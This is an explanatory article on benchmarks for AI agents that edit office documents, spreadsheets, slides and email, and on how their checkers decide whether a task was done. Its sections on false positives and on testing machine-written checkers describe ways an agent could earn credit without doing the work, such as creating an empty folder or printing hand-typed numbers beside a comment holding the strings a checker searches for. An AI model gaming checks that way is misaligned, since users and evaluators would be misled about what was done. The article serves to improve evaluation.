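# Benchmarks for AI agents that use office software, and how task completion is checked

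## How an office-software benchmark is built

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer. A person types a request, such as reformatting a report, filling in a spreadsheet or sorting a mailbox, and the agent operates the software until it judges the task done. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, names Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as existing products of this kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. An office-software benchmark estimates how often an agent finishes the work people give it.

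Scoring is the difficult part of building an office-software benchmark. A sum has an answer to compare with, but a request to tidy up a slide deck produces a changed file, and someone or something has to decide from that file whether the agent did what the user wanted. Most benchmarks use a checker, usually a script, that inspects what the agent produced and returns a score. The checker is also called an evaluator or an oracle.

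### Mouse, function call or code

Agents reach a document by one of three routes. The route closest to a person's is by mouse and keyboard. The agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click at given pixel coordinates, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. The best-known benchmark of this kind is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its agents can move the mouse, click, drag, scroll and type, and can also declare that they are waiting, that the task is finished, or that it cannot be done. Some also receive the accessibility tree, a structured description of the windows, buttons and text fields on screen that operating systems provide for assistive software such as screen readers. This route works with any program a person could use, but the agent has to click in the right place. *OSWorld* reports inaccurate clicks in more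 than three quarters of a sample of 550 failed runs from 2024.

The second route replaces the screen with typed function calls, which are named operations that each accept arguments of a fixed kind. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent operations such as `set_cell`, `send_email` and `create_event`, grouped by application, and the agent calls `switch_app` to move between groups. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) offers 46 functions for messages, calendars, contacts, to-do lists, folders, filters and settings. The agent cannot misclick, but the available functions limit which tasks the benchmark can include. OfficeBench's Word application has four operations, including writing text to a file and converting it to PDF, so the benchmark largely leaves fine formatting untested.

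An agent on the third route writes code that edits the file directly, often without starting the office program. *OfficeEval*, the benchmark that Microsoft Research introduced in *Mind the Gap* (2026), works this way. In its simpler setting, a model gets one attempt to write a Python program using standard libraries for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In the other setting, a coding agent writes, runs and repairs its programs with no set limit, and may also control Microsoft Office through its automation interface.

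In practice, agents mix the routes. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and that in another 30% terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. On OSWorld 2.0, the main official baselines typically use only mouse and keyboard, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent system tested on the same tasks, adds shell commands. Scores on the same suite can therefore measure rather different skills. The route can also matter to the user. In one OSWorld task, the agent was told to cut a video clip with the image editor GIMP but used a command-line tool instead. Checking only the finished clip would not show which program made the cut.

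### Instruction, initial state, checker

A task has three parts. The instruction is the request. The initial state is the files, application data and settings the agent starts with. The checker determines whether the final state, which is the state of those same things after the agent stops, fulfils the request. Benchmarks usually also keep the trajectory, a record of the run's actions, screenshots, tool replies and final answer, but many checkers don't use it.

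*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a case for a single document as a triple (*d*₀, *u*, *d*\*), where *d*₀ is the input document, *u* the instruction and *d*\* a reference document showing one correct result. The agent gets *d*₀ and *u* and returns an edited document *d̂*. The checker compares *d̂* with *d*\* where the instruction called for a change, and tests that selected other properties are unchanged.

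For agents that operate a whole computer, Xie and colleagues define a reward function *r*: *S* × *A* × *G* → [0, 1], where *S* is the set of possible machine states, *A* the set of actions and *G* the set of instructions. The function assigns a reward only at the end of a run. It returns 1 if the agent reached the goal, a fraction if it got partway, and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible also receives credit. The agent sees only the screen, which shows part of the machine's state, but the checker can open files, browser cookies and settings that never appeared there.

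Instructions range from one line to a page. Those in OSWorld average about 33 tokens, the word fragments that models read. OfficeEval takes its tasks from China's national computer-skills examination, so each task sets 5 to 15 operations, often with pictures of how the result should look. In *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the instruction states the goal but omits the details, which the agent has to recover from several days of simulated chat between a user and an assistant.

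The initial state supplies what a task's instructions refer to, such as the deck for "the last two slides" or the date for "tomorrow". EmailBench supplies one invented mailbox of 65 messages, written around a fixed reference time, together with 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. OSWorld tasks often start partway through someone's work, with a file already open, because that is when people tend to ask for help. For each OSWorld task, building the initial state by hand took about one hour of work, and writing the checker took about two.

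### One task from start to verdict

OSWorld appeared in April 2024, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the announcement of a later revision. Nine computer science students, all of them authors of the paper, spent some 1,800 hours on it. They collected requests from help forums, tutorials, videos and software guides, and adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. The main set has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and the appendix to *OSWorld* counts them by application:

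| Application | Tasks |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 |
| GIMP (images) | 26 |
| Operating system | 24 |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 |
| Workflows across several applications | 101 |
| **Total** | **369** |

Of the 369 tasks in *OSWorld*, 117, a little under a third, stay inside one of the three LibreOffice programs. Adding the Thunderbird tasks brings the total for office work in the narrow sense to 132. Thirty of the 369 are impossible by design. Eight depend on Google Drive, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave them out, which is why many results cover 361 tasks.

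One of OSWorld's Impress tasks is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." To set up this task, OSWorld reverts a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) to a stored snapshot, so that nothing from an earlier run survives. It then copies the task's presentation into the machine and opens it in Impress. Some tasks need further preparation, such as turning to a particular slide.

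The agent now receives the instruction and a view of the screen. It replies with short Python snippets that move the mouse and press keys. A sensible approach is to select the last two slides in the side panel, duplicate them, check the next screenshot and declare the task finished.

A configuration file that the task's author wrote in advance determines what happens next. It specifies the file to fetch from the machine, the reference document to fetch from elsewhere, the comparison function to run on the pair, and any steps to take beforehand. Those steps can affect the verdict. In a Writer task whose configuration is on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the script brings the document's window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S before it fetches anything, so an agent that made the right edit but did not save it is not penalized.

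A checker can create the reference document at the time of comparison instead of using a stored file. OSWorld's guide to its task files describes a task about saving a web page as a PDF, where the checker produces its own PDF from the same web address.

The comparison function returns a number from 0 to 1, which is the agent's score for the task. As Epoch AI points out, an agent that reaches the target state by an odd or unintended path scores the same as one that takes the obvious path.

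### What there is to inspect

Office files are fairly easy to inspect because a .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive, mostly of XML files, which are plain text with labelled parts. The format, Office Open XML, is an international standard. A .docx has one XML file for the body text, another for the styles, and a separate folder for pictures. A .xlsx has a file for each worksheet, where a cell can hold both a formula and the value that the program last calculated from it. A .pptx has a file for each slide and a list that sets their order. After the duplication task, a script should find two more slides in that list than before.

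This lets a script check many details without anyone looking at a screen, such as the font of a given word, the type of a chart, or the number of rows in a table. But two presentations that look identical can differ in their stored dates and internal identifiers, so a byte-by-byte comparison would treat them as different. A heading can also be bold because its style is bold, with no bold mark on the words themselves, so a script that searches the text for that mark would miss it. Whoever writes the checker has to decide which differences count.

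The email program Thunderbird keeps a profile folder for each user, with messages in mailbox files, filter rules and preferences in separate files, and the address book in a small database. OSWorld's checkers read that folder for most Thunderbird tasks, but when the task is to compose a message without sending it, they read the open window through the accessibility tree. Benchmarks that simulate the mail program can use more convenient formats. OfficeBench stores each message as an .eml file and each user's calendar as an .ics file, both standard text formats, and saves the whole file system when the agent stops. EmailBench takes a snapshot of its records and keeps a log of the changes the agent requested.

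### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A checker produces a false positive when it passes a task that the agent failed. Singh and colleagues give an example from email. If the user wants certain messages moved into a new folder, but the script checks only that the folder exists, an agent can pass by creating the folder without moving any messages.

A false negative is a completed task that the checker fails. The slide task could easily produce one. If the last two slides are A and B, an agent that copies the pair and pastes it at the end leaves A, B, A, B. According to the help page for Collabora Office, a suite based on LibreOffice, the Duplicate Slide command puts the copy directly after the current slide, so an agent that applies it to each slide in turn leaves A, A, B, B. The instruction permits both orders, but a checker whose only reference document has the first would fail the second.

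The two errors do not simply cancel out. Let *p* be the true share of tasks that an agent completes, *f* the share of failed tasks that the checker passes, and *m* the share of completed tasks that it fails. The reported completion rate is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker passes 5% of failed attempts (*f*) and rejects 10% of successful ones (*m*). An agent that truly completes 20% of tasks gets a reported score of 22%, and one that completes 90% gets 81.5%. The checker overstates the weak agent's score and understates the strong one's because false positives occur only on failed attempts and false negatives only on successful ones. As agents improve, overly strict checkers therefore distort the results more and lenient ones less.

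### The main suites

The seven suites below differ most in their last two columns: how the agent works, and what the checker reads afterwards.

| Suite | Date | Tasks | Applications | Route | Evidence read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | LibreOffice, Thunderbird, Chrome and other desktop programs | Mouse and keyboard; some agents add code | Saved files, program settings, browser data, accessibility tree |
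| OfficeBench | July 2024 | 300 | Word, Excel, PDF, email, calendar and helper tools | Function calls | Saved file system, including .eml and .ics files |
| OdysseyBench | August 2025 | 602 | Word, Excel, PDF, email, calendar | Function calls | Saved file system |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 108 | Desktop programs and 31 self-hosted web services | Mainly mouse and keyboard; some agents add shell commands | Final state of files, programs and web services; a model judges some items |
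| OfficeEval | June 2026 | 200 | Word, Excel, PowerPoint | Code | XML of the output file; Microsoft Office itself for some checks |
| EmailBench | September 2026 | 206 | Simulated email, calendar, contacts and to-do lists | Function calls | Snapshot of records, action log, final answer; a model judges many items |
| WordEval | 2026 | 642 | Word | Any | Properties of objects as Word reports them; saved XML for some commands |

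The number of tasks in a suite is a poor measure of how much work it contains. In WordEval, 546 of the 642 cases require a single edit, such as making one word bold. The median OSWorld task took a person just under two minutes, while the median task in OSWorld 2.0, which scores long workflows in many small parts, takes about 1.6 hours.

The suites are also not independent of one another. OdysseyBench derived 300 of its 602 tasks from OfficeBench and kept its checking method, so a weakness in those checks would probably affect both. Microsoft researchers wrote or co-wrote four of the seven (OdysseyBench, OfficeEval, EmailBench and WordEval), and two of those rely wholly or partly on Microsoft's own software to determine what a document contains. That is a reasonable standard for someone who works in Word, but a file that works perfectly well in LibreOffice could still fail.

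## Checking a document or slide deck by reading the saved file

The most common way to check a document or slide deck is to open the saved file after the agent stops and test its contents with a script. A screenshot would be a poor substitute because, as Shen, Hsieh and colleagues point out in *OS-Omni* (2026), a document can look complete while its exported file or internal formatting is wrong. Their benchmark, which covers desktops, phones and the web, gives no credit for progress that appears on the screen but not in the stored state.

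### From an existing file to an exact match

The weakest test is whether the file exists. One OfficeBench task asks the agent to summarize a picture of a notice and save the summary as notification.pdf. Wang and colleagues list `file_exist` as the check for this task, so a blank PDF with the right name would pass. The opposite test, `file_not_exist`, is more informative. If the user asks the agent to delete last month's result files, confirming that April.docx is gone checks most of the request, although an agent that emptied the whole folder would also pass.

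A keyword check searches the text for given strings. In another OfficeBench task, the agent has to copy only the user's car from a list of trades into a new file. The agent passes if that file contains "Civic" and does not contain "BMW".

Wang and colleagues had language models write both the tasks and the checks for about half of OdysseyBench. Under their written rules, the check for a Word task such as a summary should use a few of the most important keywords and no long sentences, because two good summaries rarely share a sentence. It should also split the keywords into smaller pieces and skip punctuation. A check this loose ignores the words between the keywords. For example, a check for "revenue", "12%" and "March" would pass a summary that says revenue rose 12% in March when it fell.

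A property check specifies a part of the document, a property and the value that property should have. One criterion in OfficeEval finds a particular phrase in a Word file and tests whether its typeface is STXinwei. This tests one request precisely but does not cover the rest of the document.

The strictest check compares the whole file with a reference document. To test whether an agent added the paragraph "Approved!" to the end of Application.docx, OfficeBench compares the result with a copy that already has the paragraph. This can also catch damage that nobody thought to test for, but how strict it is depends on the comparison function. A function that extracts only the text would pass a document in which every font had changed, so it would be weaker than a good property check.

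### Fetch, then compare

*OSWorld* keeps the functions that fetch the evidence, such as a file or the browser's cookies, separate from the ones that compare it and return a score.

In one task, the user wants a bookkeeping spreadsheet brought up to date from a folder of receipts. The task's configuration has four entries that matter for the check:

- `postconfig` lists steps to take first, here bringing the spreadsheet's window to the front.
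- `result` says where the agent's file should be, on the desktop of the virtual machine.
- `expected` gives the address of the reference file, my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx.
- `func` names the comparison function, `compare_table`, and a list of rules tells it which sheets and cell ranges to compare, and how closely.

The rules determine how strict a check is. The same `compare_table` function also checks a task about renaming and copying a sheet, but with rules that test the sheet names and the data in particular sheets. Sharing functions let OSWorld cover 369 tasks with 134 functions, but a bug in one function can affect many tasks.

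Later projects have kept this fetch-and-compare design. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a computer-use agent on tasks that language models write, each with a machine-written checker of this kind. Before the agent starts, the system also saves a copy of the original file that only the checker can use. The checker can then compare the agent's file with the original, without needing a reference document that shows the correct result.

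### An office exam as a benchmark

OfficeEval applies property checks on a large scale. *Mind the Gap* takes the benchmark's tasks from the practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint sections of Levels 1 and 2 of China's National Computer Rank Examination, which has tested more than 110 million people. The 66 Word, 65 Excel and 69 PowerPoint tasks have 7,118 criteria in total, or about 36 per task. Text and its formatting account for 39% of the criteria, page and slide layout for 18%, and formulas and data for 2%.

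Each task has a scoring file in XML. Each criterion has a type (such as page setup or chart), one or more rules with expected values, and a point value from the exam's marking scheme. The typeface criterion above is worth 0.8 points. The scoring program reads most properties directly from the XML of the agent's file and uses Microsoft Office for the rest, including some chart checks. Each criterion earns all of its points or none. These points add up to a score out of 100, and a model's result is its average score over the 200 tasks.

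One Microsoft Word task, about a news report on an online media forum, has 71 criteria. The requirements include a 16-point title in the typeface SimHei, pages of 18.4 by 26 cm, a watermark, and table rows 0.6 cm high. Of the criteria, 35 cover text formatting and replacement, 22 cover the table, 10 cover page setup, and 4 cover document properties.

Microsoft Research tested seven models in the single-attempt setting and two coding agents, which had up to an hour per task. These are the average scores, in percent, for the two best models and the two agents:

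| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single attempt | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 |

The weakest of the seven models, Grok-4.1-fast, scored 2.8%. Crashes explain much of the loss in the single-attempt setting, where even Claude Opus 4.7's programs ran without error on only 61.5% of tasks. For the coding agents, that share was 98–99%, but they also had access to Microsoft Office, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a second try. Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5's single attempt on 23 tasks, in some cases because its repairs corrupted a document that already worked.

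These results are for models from the first half of 2026. By November, Shen and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so 68.8% is probably an outdated estimate of what agents can do.

*Mind the Gap* compares these scores with a reference score of 95.5%, the average for solutions that exam candidates had shared in online study communities. This average is not a measure of human performance, and the solutions were not guaranteed to be correct. Microsoft Research used them to test the scoring program, since low marks for well-made documents would have pointed to a fault in the program. The solutions got full marks on 89 of the 200 tasks. The researchers inspected the lowest-scoring solutions by hand and found a mistake in every one they checked, such as a wrong font size or a missing chart element.

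This is decent evidence that the program rarely fails correct work, at least for documents made the way exam candidates make them. It is weaker evidence for files written by a Python library, which may store the same appearance differently. The inspection covered only low-scoring solutions, so it doesn't show how often the program passes incorrect work. Outsiders would struggle to check this because the exam materials are under copyright and Microsoft Research has not released the tasks or the scoring files.

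Requiring a file to pass every criterion, as OdysseyBench does with its much shorter lists, would be harsh with this many criteria. If each of *k* criteria wrongly fails a correct file with probability *q*, independently of the others, the share of correct files that fail at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For *k* = 36 and *q* = 1%, that is about 30%.

### Right on the screen, wrong in the file

An edit exists only in the program's memory until someone saves it. Some of OSWorld's scripts press Ctrl+S, which helps if the agent only forgot to save. Yang and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to fix. Their agent had to make two changes to a slide deck. It made one with the mouse in the open program and the other with code that edited the file on disk. The code saved the file without the mouse edit, but the agent concluded that everything was saved, chose "Don't Save" when it closed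 the program, and lost the mouse edit.

The checker correctly fails that run, because the user would open the deck and find half the work missing. An automatic Ctrl+S isn't a safe fix for agents that use both the mouse and code, because if the program still has the old version open, saving from it can overwrite what the code wrote.

A simpler problem is a wrong path or format. A script that fetches report.docx will find nothing if the agent saved the file as report-final.docx, or used LibreOffice's own format and saved report.odt. Whether this failure is fair depends on the instruction. OdysseyBench's rules for its task-writing models require the exact file name in the task, because an agent given a vague task may do everything correctly but save the file under another name.

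The hardest faults to avoid arise because the file format can store the same appearance in several ways. For example, a heading may be bold only because of its style. A paragraph in a .docx consists of runs, stretches of text that share the same character formatting. In python-docx, a common Python library for Word files, a run's `bold` property returns `None` when the run has no bold setting of its own and inherits the value from a style, which may in turn inherit it from another style. A script that treats `None` as "not bold" will wrongly fail a heading that is bold through its style.

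Word also splits runs for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as when someone edits a phrase in separate sessions. A script that searches single runs for the phrase "Budget for 2027" may then find no match. Slide decks have the same problem with inheritance. A slide title often has no font size of its own and inherits one from the slide's layout or the layout's master slide.

It isn't always obvious whether a difference of this kind should count. In one OfficeEval task, Claude Opus 4.7 built a page footer by hand where the task called for one of Word's built-in footers. It is reasonable to mark that wrong in an exam, because the skill being tested includes knowing where the template is, but someone who only wanted a footer might not care. *Mind the Gap* reports that, excluding crashes, 97.4% of the weighted loss it analysed for Codex came from errors of this general type, where the agent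 worked on the right object but stored the wrong property or value. The figure is rough because the researchers assigned the labels mainly from the scorer's messages and the final files, and they warn that it may be too high. Many of these errors, such as a wrong colour, would be visible on the page, but others might not be.

Changing the office program adds further differences. When LibreOffice saves a .docx, it rewrites the whole file from its own internal version of the document, so styles and default settings that the agent never touched can change. A reference document made in Word may therefore differ from a correct one saved in LibreOffice. Yang and colleagues list this among the limits of their checkers, which often depend on a particular program version or export format. They add that the checkers are inconsistently strict about file attributes, which can give nearly correct work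 a score of zero. OfficeEval guarantees the same score for the same file only if the versions of Windows and Office, the fonts and the regional settings stay fixed.

### One heading, three checkers

Take a report with three headings, all in the style Heading 1, which is not bold. The second heading is "Budget for 2027", and the user asks the agent to "make the second heading bold". Here are three checkers that someone might plausibly write:

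- *Bold mark* passes the file if any run in the second heading has its own bold mark.
- *Resolved bold* works out from the runs and their styles how the second heading will look, and passes the file if all of it is bold.
- *Reference match* passes the file if every paragraph has the same text, style name and direct formatting as in a reference document, whose author selected the heading and pressed Ctrl+B.

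The table shows their verdicts on four possible outputs.

| What the agent did | Correct? | Bold mark | Resolved bold | Reference match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected the heading and pressed Ctrl+B | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gave the heading a new style, a bold copy of Heading 1 | Yes | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Fail (wrong) |
| Made only the word "Budget" bold | No | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
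| Made the Heading 1 style bold, which changed all three headings | No | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |

No checker gets all four files right. *Bold mark* is the simplest to write but the least accurate, since it passes one bad file and fails one good one. *Reference match* passes no bad files here, but it accepts only the method used to make the reference file. If Word had stored the heading as two bold runs instead of one, a run-by-run comparison would fail even the Ctrl+B version. *Resolved bold* passes both correct files but misses the damage to the other headings because it doesn't check them.

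Checking *resolved bold* for the second heading, and also that the first and third are still not bold, gives the correct verdict on all four files. This check takes more work to write because the script has to follow the chain of styles. WordEval avoids that work by getting the final value from Word. Checking only that the file exists, or that it contains the words "Budget for 2027", would pass all four outputs and the untouched original.

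### Testing the checker

Developers can test a checker on files that they already know should pass or fail. It should fail the unedited original, an empty file, a half-finished file and the wrong file. It should also pass several correct files that differ from one another.

OS-Helix automates part of this, because people could not review thousands of machine-written checkers by hand. One model proposes a task, and a separate model writes the checker without being able to alter the instruction. The system then runs the checker on the untouched initial state. Any score above zero means that an agent could earn credit by doing nothing, and the checker goes back for repair. After that, a review model reads the checker and grades it from 1 to 5. Its main criteria are these:

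- Coverage: the checker tests every critical condition, including the right target, values, order, formatting, and anything that must not happen.
- Fetching: the paths are correct, and the code handles what it receives properly, whether that is a file or the text output of a command.
- Structure: the checker examines the contents or internal structure of the file, and not merely its existence or size.
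- Resistance to false positives: a file that is unchanged, empty, partial, out of date, in the wrong place, the wrong one, or only superficially similar should score low.

If the review finds a serious defect, the model that wrote the checker gets the criticism and tries again. The system drops the task if several repairs fail.

The list is sensible, but at this stage the system runs the checker only on the untouched file. For the other bad files, it relies on the review model to find problems by reading the code, and the model can miss a weak check. Yang and colleagues print an example task in which the agent has to sort cars in a spreadsheet into three efficiency classes and write a script that counts them. One part of the checker is supposed to confirm that the script takes its counts from the spreadsheet, but it only searches the script for strings such as "openpyxl" (a Python library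 for spreadsheets), the spreadsheet's file name, the three class names and "print". Another part compares the printed counts with the correct ones. A script that prints three correct numbers typed in by hand, below a comment containing the right strings, would get full marks from both parts.

The criteria are also one-sided, because they list seven kinds of bad file that should score low but don't require the checker to accept a second correct solution. A review like this will tend to make checkers stricter, which fits the complaint that nearly correct work scores zero.

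Evidence that checkers accept good work has to come from people or agents who do the tasks. For OSWorld, two team members who had not written a given task attempted it and reported false positives and false negatives to its author. In OfficeBench, two graduate students passed 93% of tasks, and most of their failures came from misreading the request or carelessness, which suggests that the checks rarely rejected their sound work. OdysseyBench's automatic filter kept a generated task only if OpenAI's o3 model could pass it both with the full description and with the shorter version plus the subtask instructions. Human reviewers then deliberately included some tasks that o3 had failed. This keeps hard tasks in the benchmark, but a failed run doesn't show whether the task is hard or the checker is broken. Two people later attempted a random sample of the generated tasks and passed 91% of them,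 so broken checkers are probably uncommon there.

One successful attempt shows only that a checker accepts one way of doing the task. For the heading task, a reasonable set of correct files for testing the checker would include one made with Ctrl+B, one made with a new style, one with the heading split into several runs, and one saved from LibreOffice.

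## Checking a document through the word processor itself

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn three paragraphs into a bulleted list, and the agent types a bullet character at the start of each one. The page can look exactly like one with a real list, but Word still treats the text as three ordinary paragraphs. If the agent types numbers instead, the next item is still numbered 3 after the user deletes item 2. Screen reader users notice the problem sooner, because without Word's own list formatting the software reads the items as sentences. Somerset Council's guide for document writers, *using lists correctly*, explains that this formatting gives the screen reader the start and end of the list, the number of items and the user's current position.

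A script that looks for the missing list in the saved XML has to reproduce Word's rules for styles and inheritance, as with the bold heading. It can avoid this by opening the file in Word and reading the result there. Word represents an open document as an object model, a structured set of objects such as paragraphs, tables and shapes, whose properties other programs can read and change. According to Microsoft's *ListFormat Interface*, the `ListString` property of the list object, `ListFormat`, returns the marker that a paragraph displays, so the second paragraph of an alphabetic list returns "B". Word adds this marker itself in a real list, so it is not part of the paragraph's text. If the bullet was typed, it is in the text and `ListString` is empty.

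For the bold heading, `Font.Bold` is true whether the agent pressed Ctrl+B or applied a bold style.

### How WordEval builds and checks a case

WordEval, by Park and colleagues at Microsoft and the South Korean university KAIST, applies this method to 642 cases. One instruction is "Apply bullet list formatting to all paragraphs in the document using checkmark bullets." A case of this kind goes through six steps:

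1. A generator starts from a specification that names the operation (bullet formatting), the target (all paragraphs), the parameters (checkmarks) and the state the document must be in beforehand.
2. It builds an input document that contains only what the operation needs.
3. It runs the operation in Word through COM, the Windows interface that lets one program control another, and saves the result as the reference document.
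4. It writes the instruction from the same specification. The instruction has to name something visible in the document and can't rely on hidden state such as the current selection.
5. It exports a list of the properties to compare for this case.
6. When the agent returns its file, the checker opens the file in Word and reads those properties through the same interface.

Each comparison checks a value in the agent's document against a value from the reference document, the input document or the case's own records. The case passes only if every comparison passes. Positions on the page need to match only within a numerical tolerance. The agent can make the edit by any method, including a Python library, a macro or the mouse.

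Reading and writing a document through the same interface removes much of the guesswork about how formatting should look in XML. Microsoft's *ListFormat object (Word)* describes an object that reports a paragraph's list marker and also has a method, `ApplyBulletDefault`, that creates a bulleted list. But if Word reports a property wrongly, it may do so for both documents, and the checker could miss the error. For some commands, the checker therefore also reads the saved XML to confirm that the change is in the file.

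Before release, the checker was required to accept all 642 reference documents, and it did. This shows that the parts of each case are consistent, but not that the checker would accept a different correct solution. Three experienced Word users also reviewed every case for a clear instruction, a valid input and a correct reference, and Park and colleagues corrected the faults that these reviews confirmed.

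### What has to stay the same

A checker that looks only at the target would pass an agent that made the right word bold and deleted the next paragraph. WordEval guards against this with preservation checks, which test that parts of the document the user did not ask to change are still as they were. The checks depend on the type of edit:

| Type of edit | What must match the reference | What may have to stay unchanged |
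|---|---|---|
| Character formatting | Weight, size, colour and effects of the target text | Other text and its formatting; number of paragraphs |
| List | Marker and level of the target paragraphs | Paragraph text; other lists; number of paragraphs |
| Table | Numbers of rows and columns, cell contents, borders, style | Table dimensions; other cells |
| Header or footer | Its contents and number of fields | Body text; number of sections |

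An agent that typed a checkmark before each paragraph could fail twice, once because there is no list and once because the paragraph text has changed.

These checks cover only selected properties of the document. If an agent makes a word bold and also narrows the page margins, the case can still pass unless margins are among the properties checked. This compromise is deliberate, because Word may change many small things in a file during a correct edit. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) also reads properties through Word, but it uses real documents and scores a broader preservation check separately. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that check on 89.6% of the tasks where it had to infer the right formatting.

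### From the ribbon to 231 commands

Park and colleagues chose which edits to test by starting with the controls on Word's ribbon, the strip of buttons and menus at the top of the window, and narrowing them down in four stages.

| Stage | Number left | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon entries | 5,638 | |
| Distinct commands | 2,569 | Repeated entries, and 202 with no command identifier |
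| Commands with a checkable effect on the document | 1,150 | 1,419 commands such as zoom, copy, undo and translate |
| Commands within the benchmark's scope | 992 | 158 commands for jobs such as mail merge, forms, macros and spell-checking |
| Released commands | 231 | Commands left for possible later releases |

The 231 commands include only those for which the generator could build a suitable input document, run the command automatically and verify the result. The selection therefore favours edits that suit this kind of checker.

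The 546 single-edit cases cover all 231 commands. Many commands have more than one case so that a score doesn't depend on a single setting. The generator tests up to eight options of a menu, and it tests turning switches such as bold both on and off. The other 96 cases combine two or more edits and come from 27 scenarios. One scenario is to add a column chart below a heading and then add data labels to that chart.

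This selection covers Word's features broadly but does not reflect how often people use them. Ten of the 231 commands crop a picture to a fixed ratio, such as 16:9 or 3:2, and only one makes text bold. The documents are also synthetic and mostly bare, which makes the target easier to find than in a forty-page report with a dozen similar tables. A score of 87% on WordEval therefore does not mean that an agent will get 87% of someone's Word requests right. All the instructions are in English, and repeating the scoring requires Windows and a copy of Word.

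### Results

Park and colleagues tested eight agent systems, each a language model inside a coding tool, and had three people do the same 642 tasks. These are the percentages of cases passed:

| System | Single edits | Combined edits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 67.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| OpenCode (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
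| ZCode (GLM-5.2) | 58.2 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 54.9 | 40.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3.8-27B) | 50.4 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3) | 47.3 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Humans (average of three) | 85.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

Opus 5 scored above the average of the three human participants but below the best of them, who scored 88.3%. The participants first worked from memory and Word's menus. They could then try again with outside help, as long as no script or AI made the edit for them.

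The gap between Opus 5 and the other models comes partly from whether they return a file at all. With a limit of 50 steps and ten minutes per case, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no document in 41.7% of cases, though about 97% of the documents it did return passed. GPT-5.6 returned either no file or an invalid one in 18.4% of cases. An invalid file is one that Word cannot open or that breaks the rules of the file format. Agents can produce one by unzipping a .docx and editing its XML directly. Ding and colleagues, for example, describe an XML library renaming a label in one place but leaving the old name in others.

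Difficulty also varied by feature. Averaged over the eight systems, the pass rate on single edits was 83.2% for tables and 81.1% for paragraphs, but 50.7% for SmartArt (Word's built-in diagrams) and 44.9% for pictures.

Every system scored 3 to 19 percentage points lower on combined edits. Some of this drop occurs because the chances of error compound. An agent that gets each edit right 95% of the time, independently, gets ten in a row right about 60% of the time. Opus 5 passed 88.7% of cases with two edits but only four of the six cases with seven or more.

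Compounding doesn't explain all the failures, because some edits interfere with one another. Interference was most common when edits shared a layout, such as rotating shapes and then aligning them. In these combinations, systems failed 28.1% of the edits they had passed when tested individually, compared with 5–9% in other kinds of combinations.

In 193 of the 1,701 pairs that Park and colleagues could compare, an agent instead failed an edit alone but passed it as part of a combination. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because a checker that reads only the final state can't distinguish a reversed step from a skipped one. For instance, a check for ungrouping a set of shapes passes if the agent never grouped them.

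### What Opus 5 got wrong

Opus 5 failed 83 cases. In 24 of them it returned no document, and in the other 59 it returned a valid document with something wrong in it. Park and colleagues sorted the 59 by hand, one type per case:

| Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requested object present, but with the wrong setting | 23 | 39.0% |
| Different internal structure | 20 | 33.9% |
| Missing element | 7 | 11.9% |
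| Change made to the wrong target | 4 | 6.8% |
| Wrong content | 4 | 6.8% |
| Unrequested change | 1 | 1.7% |

Wrong settings included a different shadow preset and a different footnote numbering format. Most of the missing elements were in equations, such as a matrix whose cells were still empty placeholders. In one SmartArt case, the user wanted the text filled with a colour, but Opus 5 filled the shape around it. A user would probably notice most of these errors.

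Other failures are more debatable. In sin *x* and ln *x*, Opus 5 inserted an invisible character that marks the application of a function, which didn't change how the equation looked. With some picture effects, Word's object model showed the effect the user had requested, but the saved file lacked an image layer that Word normally writes for it. These files do differ from the reference, but deciding whether the agent failed the task takes human judgement.

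### Five checkers against human judges

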